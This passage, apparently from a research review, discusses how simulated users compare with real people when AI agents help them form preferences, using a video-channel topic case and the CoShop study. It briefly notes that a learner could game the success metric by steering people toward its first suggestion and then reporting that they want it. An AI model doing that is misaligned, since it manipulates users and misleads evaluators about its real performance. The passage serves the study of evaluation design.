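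The agent can influence that answer. In another of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' sessions, a beginner wanted to start a video channel but had no topic. The person rejected the first idea, then liked alternate history and built the channel around it. The simulated user, working with a different agent, chose internet mysteries instead. The researchers classify this as a major departure from the person's goal, but it received full marks on two earlier tests.

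Both verdicts are open to question. The person's opening message asked for a topic that was in demand and needed no filming, and internet mysteries may have met that request as well as alternate history did. The real person might also have chosen internet mysteries if the second agent had suggested them. A simulator that accepted only alternate history would match the outcome of the first conversation but misrepresent someone who had started without a preference.

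*CoShop* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) considers people in this position. Success is usually measured by how much of a hidden preference the learner recovers, but for these people that measure has no clear meaning at the start of the conversation. A learner could even score well by steering them towards whatever it suggested first and then correctly reporting that they want it.

Repeating the conversation with other people would help separate a stable preference from the agent's influence. Researchers could give many people the same opening request, vary the order in which an agent suggests topics, and measure how often the final choice changes. If 40% of people switch topic when the order changes but only 5% of simulated users do, the simulated users have firmer preferences than real people, and an experiment that uses them will understate how much an agent's suggestions shape what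 people want.
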